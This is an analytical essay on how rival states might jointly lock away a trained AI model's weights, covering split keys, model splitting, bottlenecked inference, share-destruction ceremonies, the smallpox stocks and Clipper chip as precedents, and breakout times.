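Speed may improve, but 55 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed assume that every party follows the instructions and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. That assumption does not suit a treaty between rival states, which would need protection against parties that send false messages. Only four of the systems clearly provide this protection, which has considerably higher overhead. The states would also still have to trust one another not to collude, since a quorum that pools its shares can reconstruct the weights.

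### Giving each party some of the layers

Splitting the model into working pieces lets parties share control with much less computation. A neural network passes data through a series of layers, so one party can hold the first few layers and send their output to another party that holds the rest. The model runs at nearly normal speed, and neither party can run it alone.

However, a party might be able to retrain the missing piece. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, called this the model completion problem. They measured its difficulty by dividing the amount of training needed to restore a given level of performance by the amount originally needed to reach it. A result of 0 means that restoring the model takes no training, and 1 means that it takes as much as training from scratch.

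The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, trained two image-recognition networks and several game-playing agents, then wiped one layer or block of each and trained it again. Both image networks needed about 40% of the original training to recover fully, but they often regained lower levels of performance much faster. Making a network about ten times larger made no significant difference. The game-playing agents were harder to restore, partly because a damaged agent plays too badly to learn much from its own games. One type of agent recovered much more quickly when the researchers gave it a record of the original agent's play.

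For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, retraining with 40% of the original compute would take 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At the rate used earlier, this would occupy 6,400 H100 chips for two years, which inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. If retraining actually needed only 1% of the original compute, 160 chips could do it in the same time. Martic and colleagues stressed that their figures are upper limits, because they tried only a few retraining methods. They also did not test language models.

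The original owner would be best able to fill the gap because it may have years of saved answers from the complete model. These could help in much the same way as the record of play.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, suggests an uneven version called bottlenecked inference. An internationally monitored data centre would perform a small but essential part of every calculation, such as a single layer, while the owner could run the rest anywhere. Inspectors would have only one site to watch. Scher and Thiergart rate this as moderately feasible, with one to five years of development.

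The site would have to be secure against the country that hosts it, and the missing layer would have to be hard to work out or replace. The site would also receive intermediate numbers instead of readable text, so inspectors could not easily tell what the model was doing. Scher and Thiergart propose that the owner also send in all the text, and that the site repeat a small sample of the calculations to check that everything matches. To repeat a whole calculation, the site would need the other layers too, and would then have a complete plaintext copy of the weights. Bottlenecked inference is therefore better suited to supervising a model in use than to keeping its weights sealed.

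### Holding back the most valuable part

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) aims to let a company run most of a language model on cheap, insecure devices without giving the model away. It rewrites a table of weights as a sum of simpler tables, ordered by importance. For certain layers, a trusted computer keeps the few most important tables, and the insecure device gets everything else.

In three language models, removing fewer than ten of these tables from certain layers of a single block ruined the model's predictions. The researchers then tried to repair the exposed part of one model, Phi-2, by fine-tuning it on a public dataset. The repair failed when the device held between 92% and 97.5% of the model, and became easier as the device's share grew.

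The two computers also need to exchange results without exposing the secret part. Suppose the device's weight is 3 and the trusted computer needs to multiply it by 5. The trusted computer adds a random number, 9, to the 5 and sends 14. The device returns 3 × 14 = 42. The trusted computer subtracts 3 × 9 = 27, which it calculated beforehand, to get 15. Without this masking, the device could collect enough results to solve for the missing weights. In a simulation with a simplified model, the whole exchange took about a fifth of a second, including less than a thousandth of a second of work by the trusted computer.

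This is fast enough to be practical, but it depends on a trusted computer that holds the divided layers whole, and rivals have no such computer. The security proof also assumes that the exposed part gives no real help to an attacker. The main evidence for this is the fine-tuning test, but a state could make a far more determined attempt. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), which sets out the theory more formally, still calls this way of dividing the weights a heuristic. Das and colleagues note that in 2026 researchers recovered weights from schemes that protected them by shuffling.

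### A ceremony for destroying the shares

If the parties decide that nobody should ever run the model again, they could destroy the shares together. A ceremony might go like this:

1. The holders list every set of shares they have issued since sealing, including those they replaced in a refresh.
2. Each holder places the device with its share in a box that blocks radio signals. The other parties choose a random message, and the device signs it using the share as the signing key.
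3. Observers check the signature against the values that the holders published when they created the key, as in Feldman's check. This stops a holder from burning a blank device.
4. The holder burns the device in front of everyone.
5. After the last holder has finished, the parties burn all the known copies of the ciphertext.

With a quorum of six out of nine, the key cannot be recovered once four holders have destroyed every copy of their shares. The first holder to do so loses its say in any later decision to open the weights, but it does not make them easier to open, because any six holders who could open them afterwards could already have done so. A government that wants the model gone can therefore safely destroy its share first, even if the other holders might change their minds.

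| Claim | Can observers confirm it? |
|---|---|
| The device held a genuine share | Yes, from its signature |
| The device no longer exists | Yes, they saw it burn |
| The holder has no other copy of the share | No |
| The holder destroyed its shares from before each refresh | No |
| Nobody copied the data key during sealing or a later opening | No |
| The owner has no plaintext copy | No |

Outsiders have to consider a holder's motives to judge whether it kept a copy of its share. A rival of the owner usually wants the model destroyed, but a rival that has secretly stolen the other shares might prefer to keep its own share.

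### The last stocks of smallpox

Governments have already spent decades debating whether to destroy the smallpox virus stocks held by two rivals, the United States and Russia. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to approved centres. By 1984 the only known stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its stock to a laboratory in Siberia in 1994.

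Advisers to the WHO recommended destroying both stocks. The first deadline was the end of 1993, followed by 1995, 1999 and 2002. Governments postponed the decision each time, mainly so scientists could continue working on vaccines, drugs and tests. In 2002 the World Health Assembly allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for approved research without a fixed deadline, and it postponed the decision again in 2011 and 2014.

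On 1 July 2014, workers clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found six vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox. The virus in two of them could still grow. The United States had officially kept its smallpox only in Atlanta, and no one seems to have known that the vials were there. The WHO had relied largely on what laboratories and governments reported.

The Soviet Union may also have cheated deliberately. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States that the Soviets had secretly produced smallpox for weapons while they hosted one of the two official repositories.

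The smallpox case is good evidence that declarations miss copies and that research gives governments a lasting reason to delay destruction. It is a poor guide to how a split key would work, because each repository holds live virus that it can use without the other. In key-splitting terms, the quorum is one out of two and the blocking number is two, so both countries must act to destroy the official stocks and either can prevent it. If each had held half of a key instead, either could have destroyed the stocks alone by deleting its half.

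The forgotten vials were also less useful than a forgotten copy of a model would be. Someone who finds a vial of smallpox needs a specialised laboratory to use it and may become infected, while anyone with a small cluster can run a model.

### Two rivals with one share each

Suppose an owner and its main rival each hold one share of the key, and opening the weights takes both. The rival can refuse without losing anything or giving a reason, so it can demand a concession in return for its consent. If opening the model is worth 10 to the owner and harms the rival by 4, a concession worth between 4 and 10 would leave both better off. If the harm is 15, no concession would work for both.

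A rival that expects only harm from the model has no reason to wait and can destroy its share the day after sealing. The owner will foresee this, which gives it a reason to keep a hidden copy of the weights as insurance. The power to destroy its share reassures the rival, but it may also make the owner more likely to cheat.

The arrangement is more stable if each side has sealed a model and holds a share of the other's key. Suppose each side values its own model at 10 and puts the harm from the other's at 4, and both expect to open the models one day. Keeping both models is worth 6 to each side, while losing both is worth 0. Neither side will destroy its share of the other's key if it expects the other to retaliate. If the harm is 15 instead, keeping both models is worth −5, and both sides would rather lose both.

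This balance depends on the two models having similar value. A country that has sealed nothing, or only a much weaker model, has little to lose from retaliation.

### Many holders

With more holders, one government's refusal matters less, but some holders could secretly agree to use the key without the others. Combining shares is hard to detect from outside, so if six of nine governments rebuilt the key and ran the model on a small cluster, the other three might never find out. Monitoring the others is unlikely to be enough, so a member that fears this needs a share without which the key cannot be rebuilt.

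A government that wants to open the weights alone will look for the weakest of the other holders. Suppose a great power and four dependable allies have five of the six shares they need. If each of the four remaining countries has a 10% chance of giving in to bribes or threats, the chance that at least one does is 34%.

Under the earlier rule, opening the weights requires the consent of the United States, China and four of seven smaller countries. Neither power gains much by pressuring a small country, because it would still need its rival's consent. The small countries have less protection if the two powers agree, because they are then the only check on the joint decision and both powers can pressure them.

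A holder that opposes opening the weights but is overruled can deliberately lose its share and claim it was an accident. A trustee in the IACR election lost a key by accident, but a deliberate loss would have looked the same. If opening requires six of nine shares, four holders would have to do this to block it, before the others could issue replacements. If one share is indispensable, its holder could block opening alone. Regular checks that each holder still has its share would help. The agreement could also punish every loss, whatever the cause, but holders would then be tempted to hide honest mistakes or keep spare copies, which are harder to destroy later.

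### The Clipper chip

The United States once planned to divide keys between two government agencies on a large scale. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen. Each chip had its own 80-bit key. The government would split the key into two 80-bit numbers that produced it when combined with XOR, so neither number alone revealed anything about the key. NIST would keep one number and a division of the Treasury Department would keep the other.

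The chip attached to each call a short block of data containing its identity number and an encrypted copy of the call's key. A receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless this block passed a check. To listen to a call, investigators with legal authority would take the identity number to both agencies and combine the part of the chip's key that each one held.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check was only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but the block would be useless to the police. The two agencies could not have prevented this by guarding their parts of the key, because the people the system was meant to watch held the equipment. An owner who seals its weights on a machine it controls has the same advantage.

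Another weakness was that both agencies, NIST and the Treasury, were part of the executive branch and answered to the same president. Opening formally required both key parts, but one determined government could have obtained both. Few private customers bought the telephones, and the government had given up on the chip by about 1996.

Clipper differs from sealing in three ways. Its designers expected investigators to open keys routinely, for many separate chips, while a treaty body might open a model once in ten years or never. Each chip also contained its own complete key so that its user could make calls. Destroying the agencies' parts would therefore have stopped investigators from listening without locking out the user, whereas split-key custody must keep the key from the model's owner. Rival key holders are also much less likely than two American agencies to hand over their parts on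 request.

### When the owner withdraws

An owner that leaves the agreement may take its own share and a copy of the ciphertext. If decryption requires other shares too, the owner cannot yet recover the model, but it needs only those shares to do so. The remaining parties can keep their shares and hope that the owner returns, or they can destroy enough of them that the owner can never decrypt its copy.

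An AI agreement could settle in advance what happens to key shares when an owner withdraws. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. An AI agreement could set a similar period and direct the other holders to destroy their shares before it ends. An owner would then lose its model by leaving, which is a strong reason to stay, unless it had a hidden copy and so had very little to lose.

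If a country other than the owner leaves, the remaining holders can drop it when they next refresh the shares, unless its share is indispensable. In that case, they cannot replace the share without that country's help, and the weights stay locked until it returns.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long it would take a government that has decided to break an agreement to obtain the forbidden weapon, or in this case a usable model. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran would have needed two or three months to produce enough uranium for one bomb. The agreement was meant to extend that to at least a year, so that other governments could notice and respond.

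For sealed weights, breakout time is the time it takes to get the ciphertext and enough key shares, decrypt the file and load it onto chips. Decrypting and loading are quick. At five gigabytes a second, a machine decrypts a terabyte in 200 seconds. Nearly all the delay therefore depends on where the parties keep the shares.

| Situation when the owner defects | What it still has to do | Rough breakout time |
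|---|---|---|
| It has a hidden plaintext copy | Load the copy onto a small cluster | Hours |
| The ciphertext and a quorum of shares are in its territory | Seize the shares | Hours or days |
| It has the ciphertext, but too few shares | Steal or extort the rest | Unpredictable |
| It has too few shares and no ciphertext | Steal the ciphertext as well | Unpredictable, but longer |
| The holders have destroyed enough shares | Train an equivalent model | Months or years |

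Storing the ciphertext abroad adds a useful obstacle only if the owner has not kept a copy. Since the owner was present at the sealing, its rivals should probably assume that it has. Splitting the weights file instead of the key would slow a thief more, because the shares are much larger.

Other holders can interrupt a breakout by destroying their shares, which takes minutes once someone gives the order. If the order requires a week of cabinet meetings, the owner has that week to continue the breakout. Governments could authorise the guards of the shares to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, but the guards could mistake a false alarm for an attack. If an indispensable holder has a 1% chance each year of destroying its share in a false alarm, the chance that this happens within twenty years is 18%.

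A patient government would give its rivals less warning than that. It could spend years quietly stealing shares and move openly only when it needed one more. The others would then see a breakout that lasted hours. Refreshing the shares regularly would make this harder.

Once the holders destroy the key, the owner has to train a new model. At the same rate as before, 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100 chips about four months, or 10,000 chips more than three years. If the owner started three years later, 10,000 chips could finish the training in about six weeks, on the threefold yearly trend used earlier.
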